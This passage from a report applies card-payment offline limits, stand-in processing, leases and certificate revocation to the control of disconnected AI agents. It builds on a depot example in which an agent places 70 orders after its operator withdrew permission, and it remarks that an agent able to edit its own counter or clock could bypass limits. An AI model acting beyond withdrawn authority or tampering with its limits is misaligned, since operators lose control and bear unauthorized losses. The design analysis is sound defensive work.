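Its 200-euro ceiling also applies to each payment separately. How much a customer can spend over a whole outage depends on the limits and counters the bank has put on the chip. The depot's agent also had a 200-euro ceiling, but no limit on the total. If its software had included a chip-like cap of 1,000 euros between contacts with head office, orders of 200 euros each would have reached the cap at 09:25. Only three of those five orders would have come after head office withdrew permission, at a cost of 600 euros instead of 14,000.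 The cap would have blocked the other 67 orders even if head office had never withdrawn permission.

### How offline approval has worked in outages

Mastercard has already introduced offline approval in Denmark, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. When one of the worst storms in Latvia's history struck in August 2026, card payments continued in shops with generators, according to Südostschweiz's *Mastercard ermöglicht ab 2027 Kartenzahlung auch bei Netzausfällen* (2026). IT Finanzmagazin reports that many payments went through in Denmark during a technical failure in spring 2026, although the connection to the wider payment system was down.

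Because these outages were real, they are better evidence than a laboratory test that the method can keep shops trading. They are much weaker evidence that the limits were right. Both reports draw heavily on Mastercard, which is promoting the method, and neither gives the number of payments, their total value or the share that issuers would have refused if they had been reachable. Without that share, nobody can tell how often the chips approved payments on stale rules. A bank could calculate it after an outage by comparing each offline approval with the account's status at the time.

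*Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says* (Thiffault, 2026) reported in November that Baltic authorities were also strengthening payment systems against power and telecoms outages. *Switzerland to launch offline card payments by end of 2027* (Bousfield, 2026) reports that Swiss banks, payment providers and shops have confirmed plans to introduce offline card payments by that date.

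Most countries still have little backup for a payment system failure. On 1 December 2026, OMFIF, a monetary policy think tank, and Giesecke+Devrient, a payment technology company, published a survey that asked 25 central banks about a 24-hour failure of major payment systems. Only two of the banks (8%) thought that offline payments would be widely available, according to Jones (2026), in *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*. The rest were evenly split between expecting no offline payments and expecting limited or private ones. More than 70% of all the banks surveyed said that such a failure would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability.

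The survey is small, and it measures what central banks expect, not how payments performed in a real failure. Giesecke+Devrient also stands to gain if governments invest in offline payments. Still, central banks have good reason to know what their own countries can do, and the result fits the slow pace of the card changeover. Tronco (2026) also reports in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* that 71% of the banks named offline payment as one of the issues most in need of public-sector intervention. This is probably because banks and shops pay for their own equipment, while much of the benefit in a crisis goes to others.

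Tronco also cites a Federal Reserve staff note from August 2024 that found no digital payment system in real use that worked entirely offline. This is compatible with the Danish and Latvian reports, because a chip can approve a payment offline, but the money moves between banks only after the terminal reconnects and sends its stored payments. An agent that opens a valve or sends an order has no such gap between decision and effect unless its designers build one.

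### Which parts could work for AI agents

Chip cards show that an organization can let a device make decisions offline without giving it unlimited authority. The issuer grants the authority beforehand, limits the size and number of offline payments, and stores those limits where the cardholder can't easily change them. An AI agent's operator could do the same. The operator should keep the count of offline decisions where the agent can't edit it, because otherwise the agent could bypass the limit.

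A limit on the number of actions also suits software, because software might place two orders or two thousand during a ten-minute permission. A permission for five orders caps the total at five, however fast the software runs.

A shop that has never dealt with a card's issuer can also confirm on the spot that the card is genuine and get a response based on the issuer's limits. The depot's suppliers, by contrast, see only an order and have to assume that somebody authorized it. The signed mandates that South describes for purchasing agents could fill this gap if suppliers checked them. A signature alone would not be enough, though, because a supplier that saw only its own orders could not tell how much the agent had already spent elsewhere. A card's chip can keep the count because it takes part in every payment. An agent would need something similar, such as a secure module at the depot that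 has to sign each order and stops signing at the cap.

The comparison with card terminals is weakest where it depends on money. Payments can be added up, so an issuer can compare a hundred small purchases with one large one, estimate its losses from past cases and set a limit to match. An agent that runs a water network might open a valve, silence an alarm and send a technician home, and there is no obvious way to add up those three actions. A shop can also refund a payment, while the agent may be unable to undo its actions, for example if opening the valve causes a flood.

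Payments do offer a partial answer, because cards have never relied on the amount alone. The issuer can allow goods and forbid cash, whatever the sum. Jones reports that in the few places where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel. An operator could likewise set a separate limit for each kind of agent action, with a limit of zero for irreversible actions so that they always need live approval. For example, the depot's agent might be allowed to order filters offline but need live approval to sign a lease.

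This works as long as someone can tell from an action's description how much harm it could do, but often they can't. Suppose the depot's agent buys a 60-euro set of filters and then cancels a 60-euro order for brake fluid. Both actions involve the same supplier and amount, and either could be routine. But if the cancelled order was the last one due before a week of inspections, cancelling it could take every lorry at the depot off the road, and no limit in euros would have caught it.

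## Stand-in processing: deciding in place of an absent authority

A shop's terminal can send a payment request successfully but get no answer because the bank that issued the card is down. The card network, or a processor working for the issuer, then approves or declines the payment in the issuer's place. This is called stand-in processing (STIP). In offline authorization, by contrast, the chip and terminal decide because the shop can't reach anyone.

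Stand-in processing is as old as Visa's network, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* (2020). It backs up every issuer on the network during routine maintenance and breakdowns.

### From silence to an answer

The sequence runs as follows:

1. Before any outage, the issuer sets parameters for the stand-in. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing*, a guide from a payment processor, lists card products, spending limits and risk thresholds among them. The issuer can also supply account balances.
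2. A payment request reaches the issuer's systems, or fails to. Visa (2024) gives issuers ten seconds to answer a request from a shop, or five seconds in Europe.
3. If no answer arrives in time, Visa applies the parameters and answers for the issuer. Mastercard also passes the request to its stand-in service, unless the issuer has named another provider.
4. If the stand-in approves, Visa issues an authorization code, and the acquirer must give it to the shop.
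5. The stand-in stores an "advice" message recording its decision. In Paymentology's system, these messages wait in a queue and go to the issuer once it is back online.

A stand-in approval looks like any other at the till, but the message behind it includes a code for who answered and why. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details*, a reference page from another processor, lists these codes. On a Visa payment, 1 means the stand-in answered because the request timed out, 4 means it answered because the issuer was unavailable, and 5 means the issuer answered. AI agents would need an equivalent, so that an investigator who finds 72 approved orders can tell whether head office approved them or something else did so in its name.

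Because the handover depends on a timer, Visa treats a slow issuer as an absent one. If a bank decides to refuse a payment in the eleventh second, Visa may already have approved it. Nor can an issuer gain time by sending a "referral", a reply that neither approves nor declines. Visa forbids referrals, and if an issuer sends one anyway, Visa applies the stand-in parameters.

Ten seconds is enough time for a bank's computer to respond. If an agent's overseer is a person, the same limit would pass nearly every decision to the stand-in, even when the person was already reading the request. The operator would have to set the wait according to how quickly people answer and how long the action can be delayed.

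A stand-in can decline every request, as Paymentology's basic version does with payments the issuer fails to answer. Its enhanced version can approve those that meet the issuer's criteria.

### Parameters and responsibility

Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require issuers to use the stand-in service for all their Mastercard cards and make them liable for every payment it authorizes. Issuers may set limits above Mastercard's defaults but not below them. They can block all requests only where regulation rules out stand-in processing or a range of card numbers is inactive. Some regions have variations on these rules. Mastercard itself may decline some or all requests on a range of card numbers if it detects fraud there.

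So the issuer is responsible for decisions made under limits it only partly chose. Mastercard benefits from keeping those limits generous, because a refused card reflects badly on the brand, while the issuer bears the cost of a bad approval. A company that sold AI agents and also ran the stand-in for them would have a similar reason to favour approvals, since customers notice when an agent stops. An operator should insist on being able to set any limit to zero.

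Issuers can also give the stand-in information about particular accounts, so that it can take a reported theft into account when deciding. Visa requires issuers to keep a screening list of cards reported lost, stolen or counterfeit, along with accounts that must always be refused, always be approved or be held to special limits. Visa scheduled a related screening service to be enabled automatically for all issuers in April 2026. For card programmes newly enabled by that change, Marqeta's *Card Network Certifications* describes a default setup in which the authorization part of the list applies only during stand-in processing.

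The networks also press issuers to restore service. Mastercard limits scheduled maintenance affecting US cash machine transactions to two hours at a time and ten hours a month, between 1 and 5 a.m. New York time. For cash machines and its Maestro debit cards, it also treats an issuer as substandard if more than 2% of transactions fail for two months running because the issuer was unavailable, malfunctioning or too slow. Penalties start at $15,000. This pressure matters because a good stand-in makes an outage less disruptive, and so less urgent to fix. An operator whose agents run smoothly under a stand-in could easily put off repairing a faulty oversight link.

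### A model that imitates the bank

Traditional stand-in processing applied fixed parameters to all accounts in a range of card numbers, whatever their history, and issuers tended to set those parameters too strictly. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, the company's own account of the system it launched in October 2020, gives the approval rate under traditional stand-in processing as 67%, against 93% when issuers decide for themselves. In February 2019, a large Canadian processor was out for eight hours, and the stand-in declined all 600,000 payments. Visa put the number of payments affected by outages at 101 million a year.

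Smarter STIP replaces much of this with a prediction of what the issuer would have decided. The model has to imitate the issuer's whole approach rather than only detect fraud, because most refusals happen when the customer has reached a spending limit or doesn't have enough money.

Visa's engineers tried several methods and got the best results from a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. They treated each account's payment history as one sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. They trained separate versions for six regions, using billions of payments from a six-month period. Nearly all of these were ordinary payments that the issuer had decided itself. Outage payments were too few, and they lacked reliable labels, or records of the right answer, because nobody records what an unavailable issuer would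 have decided.

Visa reports that the model matched issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time. On its product page, Visa claims "up to 95%", and a footnote describes the figure as an average from an internal simulation on payments from the last quarter of 2019. The test was therefore offline and came before the launch.

The figure also needs a baseline, because if issuers approve 93% of payments, a stand-in that approved everything would agree with them 93% of the time. The table below applies Visa's averages to 1,000 payments, of which the issuer would approve 930. For the model, it also uses Visa's finding that the model's approval rate stayed within about one percentage point of the issuer's over six months. The numbers are rough because that finding comes from the US version, while Visa's other figures are global.

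| How the stand-in decides | Agrees with the issuer | Approves what the issuer would refuse | Refuses what the issuer would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 930 | 70 | 0 |
| Model with 95% agreement | 950 | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |
| Fixed rules with 67% approval | At most 740 | Up to 70 | At least 260 |

The model is a large improvement on the fixed rules, but it would still approve roughly three or four in ten of the payments that the issuer would refuse, which is much less reassuring than the 95% figure. This may be acceptable to a bank, since many of those payments are only slightly over a limit. An overseer whose main job is to catch the rare action that should not go ahead needs to know what share of the issuer's refusals the model would also refuse, and Visa doesn't publish that figure.

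Before the launch, Visa also claimed that the system could cut declines by up to 50% "in some cases", according to the trade news site Finextra. Matching issuers' average approval rate would cut them further, from 33 in 100 to 7, so Visa was either being cautious or allowing for limits that issuers place on the model.

There is little evidence from real outages. Visa reports that when one European bank went down, approvals rose by more than 30% for payments without a physical card and 20% for those made in person. More customers could pay, but these figures don't show whether the model approved the payments the bank would have approved, because two systems can approve the same share of payments without approving the same ones. The bank could have checked this by reviewing the payments afterwards and recording what it would have decided, but Visa reports no such check.

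Visa still sells Smarter STIP as part of its VisaNet +AI group of services. Under Visa's 2024 rules, participating issuers are responsible for setting its parameters, which override any conflicting stand-in parameters. Issuers therefore keep some control over the model.

### The case for a stand-in overseer

An AI agent's operator could adopt the same arrangement. While the operator is out of contact, the agent would send its requests to a stand-in overseer, a separate system that approves or refuses them on the operator's behalf. The argument for letting the agent act on those approvals has three premises:

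1. The operator's decisions are predictable from its past ones.
2. The agent can reach the stand-in when it can't reach the operator.
3. The operator accepts being bound by what the stand-in decides.

If all three hold, an approval from the stand-in is nearly as good as one from the operator, and the work can continue. Unlike a simple spending cap, a stand-in could tell a routine purchase from a strange one.

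### Predicting the operator

Payments are close to the best possible case for prediction, because Visa had billions of past decisions on the same yes-or-no question. The depot has almost no such record, since head office gave its agent one standing permission and has never ruled on an individual order.

Head office could build a record by reviewing each order for a few months while a trial stand-in judged the same orders. The record would show how often the two disagreed, and on what. A modern language model might also need far fewer examples than Visa's network did, since it could use head office's reasons as well as its answers.

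Even then, the record would consist mostly of routine orders, such as filters and brake pads. A predictor could agree with head office on 95% of orders and still be wrong about every unusual one, where an overseer is most useful. The sensible course is to measure agreement separately for each kind of action and let the stand-in approve only the kinds with a decent record.

A shopper whose card is refused usually tries once more or pays in cash, but an agent can rewrite its request many times in a minute. Past requests are therefore a poor guide to what the predictor will face, because nobody wrote them in response to its refusals. Card networks already limit repeated attempts. After a refusal for a stolen card or closed account, Visa forbids the shop to try that card again. After a refusal for a reason such as insufficient funds, it allows up to 15 more attempts in 30 days, and the shop must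 not deliberately alter details such as its country or line of business between attempts. A stand-in overseer would need rules at least as strict, counting attempts at the same action however the agent words them.

### Reaching the stand-in

The card network can stand in for a bank because it sits between the bank and the shop. Many agents have no such intermediary. If a field robot loses its only radio link, it loses contact with both the operator and every remote stand-in. The operator could install a stand-in on the robot, but, like a card's chip, it would have to decide using whatever information it had when the link failed.

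The depot is better placed, because its connection to suppliers still works when the link to head office fails. It might be able to use that connection to reach a stand-in run by an outside company. The stand-in would have to share as little as possible with head office, since one in the same data centre, or behind the same login system, would probably go down at the same time.

Stand-ins also fail. Mastercard has a further fallback, called X-Code, for when the issuer or the stand-in can't make a decision, and in June 2026 it extended this to payments that use a digital token in place of the card number, according to SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates*. A predictive model adds another possible point of failure, since Visa had to build a new connection between its payment system and the separate platform that runs the model. Designers of a stand-in overseer still have to specify what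 the agent does when the stand-in doesn't respond either.

### Agreeing to be bound

In payments this premise holds because the card networks made it a condition of membership. Mastercard makes issuers liable for transactions the stand-in authorizes, and Visa requires an issuer to pay the acquirer for purchases made with a valid card. A shop can therefore hand over the goods without needing to know who approved the sale.

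Head office could make its suppliers a similar promise to honour any order that carried the stand-in's approval, up to an agreed total. Suppliers wouldn't need to worry about head office disowning an order at 15:00, and head office would know the most it could owe.

Such a promise works for money because the party that makes it also pays. It is much less useful for an agent that controls a water network. The operator can agree to accept a stand-in's decision to open a valve, but it can't accept a flood on behalf of people downstream who never agreed to the arrangement. The operator's consent therefore isn't enough to justify relying on a prediction when the action can injure outsiders.

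### Decisions made after the link failed

The most serious objection concerns timing. A predictor trained on the past has no information about a decision made since the link failed.

Suppose two mornings at the depot are identical until the link fails at 09:00. At 09:10, head office withdraws the buying permission on the first morning but not on the second. If nothing else reaches the stand-in, it has the same information on both mornings and will answer the agent's orders the same way. It will therefore either wrongly approve them on the first morning or wrongly refuse them on the second. More training data or a better model can't help, because nothing the stand-in receives distinguishes the two mornings.

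A good predictor could make matters worse. The more consistently head office has approved orders for filters, the more confidently the stand-in will approve the next one, and depot staff may take that confidence as a reason not to worry.

The errors also occur together. A stolen-card report during an outage changes the right answer for one account among thousands, so it barely affects the stand-in's average accuracy. But if head office withdraws the agent's permission, the right answer changes for all 70 remaining orders at once. An accuracy of 95% across many independent customers is therefore weak evidence of how an agent's overseer would perform after such a withdrawal. Visa has not published a test in which an issuer changed its rules while out of contact. Its simulation compared the model with issuers that were online and deciding as usual.

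The objection is weaker if the stand-in can see the reason for the change. Suppose head office withdraws permission because a supplier has doubled its prices. A stand-in that sees the same prices might refuse the orders without hearing from head office. But if the reason is a budget cut or a call from a lawyer, the stand-in will find no sign of it at the depot.

A better answer is to let the operator send its decisions to the stand-in directly, as issuers do with their lists of stolen cards. Whether this works depends on what has failed:

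| What has failed | Can the agent reach the stand-in? | Can head office update the stand-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the link between the depot and head office | Yes | Yes |
| Head office's own systems | Yes | Only if staff have another way in |
| All of the depot's connections | Only if the stand-in is on site | No |

In the first case, the stand-in hardly needs to predict anything. Head office withdraws the permission at 09:10 and sends the withdrawal to the stand-in, which refuses every later order. The agent places two orders instead of 72, for at most 400 euros. A list of current permissions that both sides can reach would work as well as a neural network.

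Prediction matters more when head office itself is down, as it usually is in stand-in processing. Even then, a withdrawal of permission should override the stand-in's forecast, and staff should be able to send one by a simple route that doesn't rely on the failed systems, such as a phone call to the company that runs the stand-in. If they can't, the stand-in's approvals are guesses about what the operator still wants, and they need the same caps on number and value as any other decision made on old rules.

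## Staleness limits: bounding what an agent may do before it must check in

A staleness limit caps what an agent may do before it must confirm its rules again. It suits a disconnected agent because it works even if nobody at the site knows whether the rules have changed. The depot's software can't receive notice of the withdrawal at 09:10, but it can still apply a limit based on elapsed time, the number of orders or their total price.

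### Four measures

An operator can set the limit in elapsed time, number of actions, total value or class of action. Each measure leaves something uncapped.

| Measure | Example at the depot | What it leaves uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | No orders more than two hours after the last contact | How many orders the agent places in that time, and what they cost |
| Number of actions | Ten orders between contacts | The size of each order, and the age of the rules if the agent is slow |
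| Total value | 1,000 euros between contacts | Actions without a price, such as cancelling a delivery, and the age of the rules |
| Class of action | Filters and brake pads only | How many the agent buys, at what cost and for how long |

An agent that places one order a month, and may place ten before checking in, could act on unconfirmed rules for most of a year. A limit by class of action, which Mindburn's note on stale policy also favours, depends on somebody having sorted the actions correctly beforehand.

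The depot's existing 200-euro ceiling doesn't fill any of these gaps because it applies to each order separately, like a card terminal's floor limit. But operators can combine measures and have the agent stop at whichever limit it reaches first.

### Leases

A lease is a permission that lapses unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. In their example, it works as follows:

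1. A workstation fetches a program from the server, which grants it a lease of ten seconds.
2. For those ten seconds, the workstation can reopen its copy without asking the server.
3. After that, it has to extend the lease before using the copy again. If the program has changed, it gets the new version.
4. If somebody wants to change the program during the lease, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval, and a holder that approves discards its copy. If a holder doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

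In the fourth step, the server delays the change so that the workstation never uses a stale copy. Head office may not want that delay when it withdraws a permission, but with a lease it would still know when the agent will stop. If the depot had renewed a two-hour lease at 09:00, head office would know at 09:10, without hearing from the depot, that the orders would end by 11:00.

That conclusion depends on the clocks. Gray and Cheriton note that a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after the server considers it expired. A fast clock only causes extra renewals. They therefore shorten the term the holder can use to allow for clock error and message travel time. An agent's operator should do the same and keep the clock where the agent can't change it.

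Short leases reduce the wait after a failure but need more renewals. If a workstation reads files *R* times a second and can use each lease for *t* seconds, then its renewal traffic, as a share of the traffic from checking before every read, is

1 / (1 + *Rt*)

because one renewal covers the read that prompted it and the *Rt* reads that follow. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cuts the traffic to about 10%. Tripling the lease to 30 seconds cuts it only to about 4%. They concluded that around ten seconds was a good choice, since longer leases saved little and had all the disadvantages of a long wait.

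The measurements came from one workstation recompiling a program in the 1980s, so the ten-second figure should not carry over to agents. The trade-off should still have the same shape for agents, because that shape follows from the arithmetic.

For an agent, renewal traffic often matters less than the effects of an outage. Gray and Cheriton assumed that failures were rare enough to have little effect on average performance. In a six-hour outage, a ten-second lease would stop the depot's agent almost at once and keep it idle until 15:00. A longer lease lets more work continue, but it also lets the agent do more after a withdrawal. Head office therefore has to consider the likely length of outages when it chooses the lease term.

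The older Andrew file system shows what can happen without a lease. Its prototype checked with the server whenever a user opened a file, which overloaded the server as the system grew. Its designers then relied on the server to notify workstations of changes, which amounted to a lease with no end. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation could continue with stale data. To limit this, workstations contacted the server every ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton argued that a short lease would have avoided the inconsistency. The depot's permission also has no end date, and the depot's software has no ten-minute check.

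### Why speed matters

A time limit that is strict for a person can be very loose for software. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates how loose, using ideas from processor design. In a processor, several cores hold copies of the same data and must be notified when it changes. The paper compares four ways an agent can lose a permission. In the formulas below, *v* is the number of actions the agent takes per unit of time.

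| Method | How the agent loses the permission | Most unauthorized actions | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The authority sends a message as soon as it withdraws the permission | *v* × message delay | 500 |
| Check on use | The agent checks the permission at intervals as it works | *v* × (message delay + time between checks) | 2,400 |
| Time-limited permission | The permission expires | *v* × duration | 6,000 |
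| Action-limited permission | The agent uses up its allowance of *n* actions and has to ask for more | *n* | 50 |

The results come from a simulation of one agent updating sales records at 100 actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The authority withdraws the agent's permission at the start. Messages take five ticks to arrive, the agent checks every 23 ticks, the time-limited permission lasts 60 ticks, and the action-limited one allows 50 actions.

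Under the last method, an agent can take at most *n* unauthorized actions. Suppose it has used *k* of its *n* actions when the authority withdraws the permission. It can take the remaining *n* − *k* actions, but then it has to request a new allowance, and the authority refuses. A faster agent only reaches the refusal sooner. A rate limit slows the agent down but doesn't cap the total, because the permission stays in place and the unauthorized actions continue.

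The 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 depends on the settings, which makes it less impressive. A permission that lasted half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions. Because the agent acts at a constant speed, the simulation mostly repeats the formulas, and all ten runs gave identical results. For check on use, Parakhin predicts 2,400 by assuming a delay of one tick, but the listed delay is five ticks, which would make the bound 2,800.

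The difference in how the limits respond to speed does hold up. If the agent worked ten times as fast, the time-limited permission would allow 60,000 unauthorized actions, while the action-limited one would still allow 50. Parakhin credits the OpenID Foundation with independently proposing action-limited permissions in the paper by South.

A smaller allowance requires more frequent renewal. With an allowance of *n* actions, about 1/*n* of actions require a renewal, which is 2% for an allowance of 50 and 10% for an allowance of ten. This formula is nearly the same as Gray and Cheriton's, in which *Rt* is the number of reads that a lease covers.

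#### When the action limit did not win

In Parakhin's banking scenario, a permission to process payments passes from a user down a chain of three agents, and the authority withdraws it at tick 100. Each agent has a 50% chance of acting in any tick. Immediate notice allowed the fewest unauthorized actions, an average of 14.9. Time-limited permissions allowed 29.9, action-limited ones 32.3 and check on use 35.3.

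The main reason is that these agents act only once every two ticks, so an allowance of 60 actions lasts 120 ticks on average, as long as the time-limited permission. The authority also happened to withdraw the permission when the time limit had only 20 ticks left. If the authority had withdrawn it just after a renewal, the time limit would have done much worse.

Action limits also gave the least consistent results, with a standard deviation of 13.0, compared with about 3 for the other methods. What the agents could still do depended on how much of their allowances they had left. The limit of *n* applies to each permission separately, so three agents with 60 actions each could take 180 in total.

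Parakhin's largest ratio came from a third scenario, in which an agent suddenly speeds up and a monitoring system withdraws its permission. The time-limited permission allowed about 2,951 unauthorized actions and the action-limited one 16. But the time-limited permission lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so the time limit never took effect. Check on use allowed about 11 unauthorized actions and immediate notice 108, whereas in the banking scenario immediate notice allowed fewer.

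#### What the bounds assume

The bounds for immediate notice and check on use assume a working link. During the depot's outage, the withdrawal takes five hours and 50 minutes to arrive. At 12 orders an hour, the formula for immediate notice gives 70 orders, the same as having no limit. Check on use gives the same result if the software carries on whenever a check fails.

During an outage, an operator can count on only two of Parakhin's four methods, the time and action limits, because the agent's own site can apply them without contacting anyone.

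A limit on the number of actions doesn't limit their harm, because reading a record and deleting a database each count as one action. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker who controlled an agent could use the allowance on the most damaging actions available, and leaves this as an open problem. An agent also keeps any information it has read, such as the contents of 50 customer records, after its permission ends.

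A permission that ends after 50 actions or one hour, whichever comes first, limits both how much a fast agent can do and how long it can wait before doing it. Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten actions a second should not hold time-limited permissions, but they still need a time limit alongside the action limit. Without one, a fast agent could sit idle for a month and then resume with its allowance intact.

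### The limits at the depot

The table shows what effect different limits would have had during the depot's outage, which lasted from 09:00 to 15:00. The withdrawal came at 09:10, and the agent placed an order of up to 200 euros every five minutes.

| Limit since last contact | Last order | Orders after the withdrawal | Most they can have cost | Orders held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15:00 | 70 | 14,000 euros | 0 |
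| Two hours | 11:00 | 22 | 4,400 euros | 48 |
| Ten orders | 09:50 | 8 | 1,600 euros | 62 |

The last column shows how many orders that head office wanted would be held back by the limit on a day when head office has not withdrawn anything. For the ten-order limit, that number is 62. Most outages probably don't coincide with a change in the rules, so the limit would hold back wanted orders far more often than it would benefit the depot.

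The ten-order limit is stricter here only because of how fast the agent works. If the agent ordered at a different speed, the number of orders after the withdrawal would change as follows:

| Orders per hour | With a two-hour limit | With a ten-order limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 22 | 8 |
| 120 | 220 | 0 |

If the agent places one order an hour, it never reaches its ten-order limit, and the two-hour limit works better. If it places 120 an hour, it reaches the ten-order limit by 09:05, before the withdrawal, while the two-hour limit allows up to 44,000 euros of unauthorized orders.

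When it sets the limit, head office should plan for a withdrawal immediately after the last contact, which could leave all ten orders unauthorized, at a cost of 2,000 euros. If head office can afford to lose no more than that, the agent can work for 50 minutes without contact. This is enough if outages usually last 20 minutes, but not if they last an afternoon. If head office lowered the ceiling on offline orders to 50 euros, the agent could place 40 orders over three hours and 20 minutes with the same maximum loss, but it would have to wait for the link to return before buying anything that costs more.

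The timing of renewal also matters. In Parakhin's design, the agent asks for more only after using up its allowance, so an outage might begin when it has one order left. At 12 orders an hour, the depot could easily renew after every order. The agent would then begin each outage with a full allowance and learn of most withdrawals sooner.

### Limits that shops already use

Shops that take card payments during an outage and ask for approval later also work under staleness limits. Vori, which supplies checkout software to shops, by default lets a shop store up to 100 payments of up to 500 dollars each, for up to 48 hours. The shop can therefore have at most 50,000 dollars at stake under one set of these limits.

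Vori doesn't state whether the 100-payment limit applies per terminal or per store. Three details suggest that it applies per terminal: the shop has to load the settings onto every payment terminal, Vori describes payments as queuing "on the lane", meaning at an individual checkout, and the terminal itself rejects further payments if the stored ones are too old. If so, a shop with ten checkouts could store 1,000 payments worth up to 500,000 dollars.

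The figures probably come from a supplier, since Datacap's *EMV Store and Forward fields on PSCS* lists settings with the same names and the same defaults of 100 payments and 500 dollars. One of Datacap's products lets a shop raise the number of payments to 9,999.

Other payment companies are clearer about where the limit applies. Adyen's *Offline payments* gives the maximum number of stored payments "per terminal". PayPal's *What are Offline payments?* and Square's *Offline Payments* give limits for each device. Stripe's *Collect card payments while offline* sets a maximum for each payment and encourages shops to add their own limits, using a running count and total that Stripe's software provides.

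| Company | Each payment | Number stored | Total value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vori (default) | 500 dollars | 100 | No separate limit listed | 48 hours |
| Adyen | The shop sets it | The shop sets it | No separate limit listed | 24 hours on mobile devices |
| PayPal | 1,000 dollars | No limit listed | 10,000 dollars | 24 hours |
| Square | Varies by seller | 1,000 | Varies by seller | 24 hours |
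| Stripe | 10,000 dollars | Left to the shop | Left to the shop | No limit listed for stored payments |

PayPal's total limit is far lower than Vori's 50,000 dollars, even though PayPal allows larger individual payments. Some companies also restrict the types of payment accepted offline. Adyen lets shops exclude certain types of card, and Vori can't process gift cards or US food benefits offline.

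If each device has its own limit, the total possible loss grows with the number of devices. Disconnected devices can't share a running total, so an operator has to divide the overall limit between them beforehand. If the haulage company has five depots and can afford to lose 10,000 euros overall, it can give each depot an allowance of 2,000. One depot may then run out while another has most of its allowance left, but the company's total stays within the limit. The allowance should apply to the whole site rather than to each running copy of the agent, because starting another copy of a program is much easier than installing another card terminal.

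These companies also start the clock at different times. Vori's terminals stop when a stored payment is more than 48 hours old, so the clock starts with the first payment of the outage. Adyen's 24-hour limit on mobile devices runs from the last time its platform confirmed that the device was secure. An agent needs a clock like Adyen's. If the depot lost contact on Friday evening and placed its first order on Monday morning, a clock like Vori's would start on Monday, when the rules were already more than two days old.

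Operators shouldn't copy the amounts, either. Adyen reports that banks approve at least 95% of stored payments, so a shop with 50,000 dollars in its queue might expect to lose 2,500 and will almost never lose its full limit. But once head office withdraws the agent's permission, every order the agent places is unauthorized, so it could easily reach its limit the first time a withdrawal coincides with a long outage.

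### Who should set the limit

Rivest (1998), in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, argued that the party relying on a permission should decide how recent the proof of that permission must be. The company that grants the permission may want it to last a long time, because renewals are a nuisance, while the relying party may want proof issued the same day.

Rivest was writing about digital certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to someone or that its holder may do something. Issuers commonly publish a list of revoked certificates, perhaps once a week. In Rivest's example, an electronic badge checker on the door of a sensitive room may require proof of employment that is no more than a day old, which a weekly list can't provide. The people relying on the checker risk letting in somebody who has just been fired, so they should decide how recent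 the proof must be, and the person at the door has to obtain it.

In *A response to "Can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied that some of Rivest's case rested on assumptions about the setting rather than on anything inherent in revocation lists. They found that lists were the most efficient way to announce revocations in some settings.

They also disputed who runs the risk, as Li and Feigenbaum recount in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*. When a shopper sends a card number to a website, the shopper's browser relies on the site's certificate. But the shopper has limited liability for card fraud, while the merchant's reputation is at stake. On this view, the party relying on the certificate has less to lose than the party presenting it.

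This example didn't persuade Li and Feigenbaum, because the damage to a merchant's reputation from one more fraudulent payment is small and hard to measure. But they agreed that whoever bears the risk should set the requirement. If an insurer covers the shopper's losses, it has the strongest reason to decide how fresh the proof must be. Only the shopper's side can enforce that rule when the browser accepts the certificate, because the insurer isn't present. The insurer can insist on evidence afterwards and refuse to pay if the shopper ignored the rule.

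This is the most useful of the three positions for agents, because it separates setting a limit from enforcing it. At the depot, the answer depends on who pays for unauthorized orders. If head office has promised to honour every order, it bears the loss and should set the limit, which the depot's software then enforces. If head office can disown orders placed after 09:10, the suppliers bear the loss and should be able to demand recent proof of the agent's permission, such as a signed, timestamped statement from head office.

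Under either arrangement, the agent should have no say in the limit. In Rivest's terms, the agent is the person at the door showing a badge, and it would be odd to let that person decide how old the badge can be.

More than one party can set a limit, and the strictest then applies. Suppose head office allows two hours but a supplier accepts only proof issued within the last hour. The depot can't obtain new proof while the link is down, so it must stop ordering from that supplier at 10:00. However, a supplier can't demand more recent proof than head office issues. Li and Feigenbaum note that if the issuer publishes its list once a day, nobody can insist on anything fresher.

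Rivest also suggested giving a certificate two end dates, to serve parties with different needs. The issuer guarantees that the certificate is good until the first date. Between the two dates it is probably still good, so a party with little at stake can accept it, while a more careful party can ask for a newer certificate. Nobody should accept it after the second date.

Head office could issue the depot's permission in this form, guaranteed for half an hour and probable for another three and a half hours. A supplier of filters might take orders until 13:00, and a supplier of engines only until 09:30. The guarantee means head office has to honour orders from the first half-hour even if it changes its mind at 09:10, but suppliers can fill those orders without checking.

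In all these arrangements, the party at risk either sets the limit or can refuse the transaction. People downstream of an automated water network can do neither, and the operator may prefer a long limit because it keeps the network running. A regulator would have to set a maximum on the residents' behalf, and the operator could choose a shorter limit but not a longer one.

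## Stopping or continuing when contact is lost

A staleness limit sets when an agent's offline permission expires, but not what the agent should do then. A system that fails closed stops acting when it can't confirm its rules, while one that fails open continues. Degraded mode is a middle option that limits a disconnected agent to a reduced set of actions the operator has chosen in advance.

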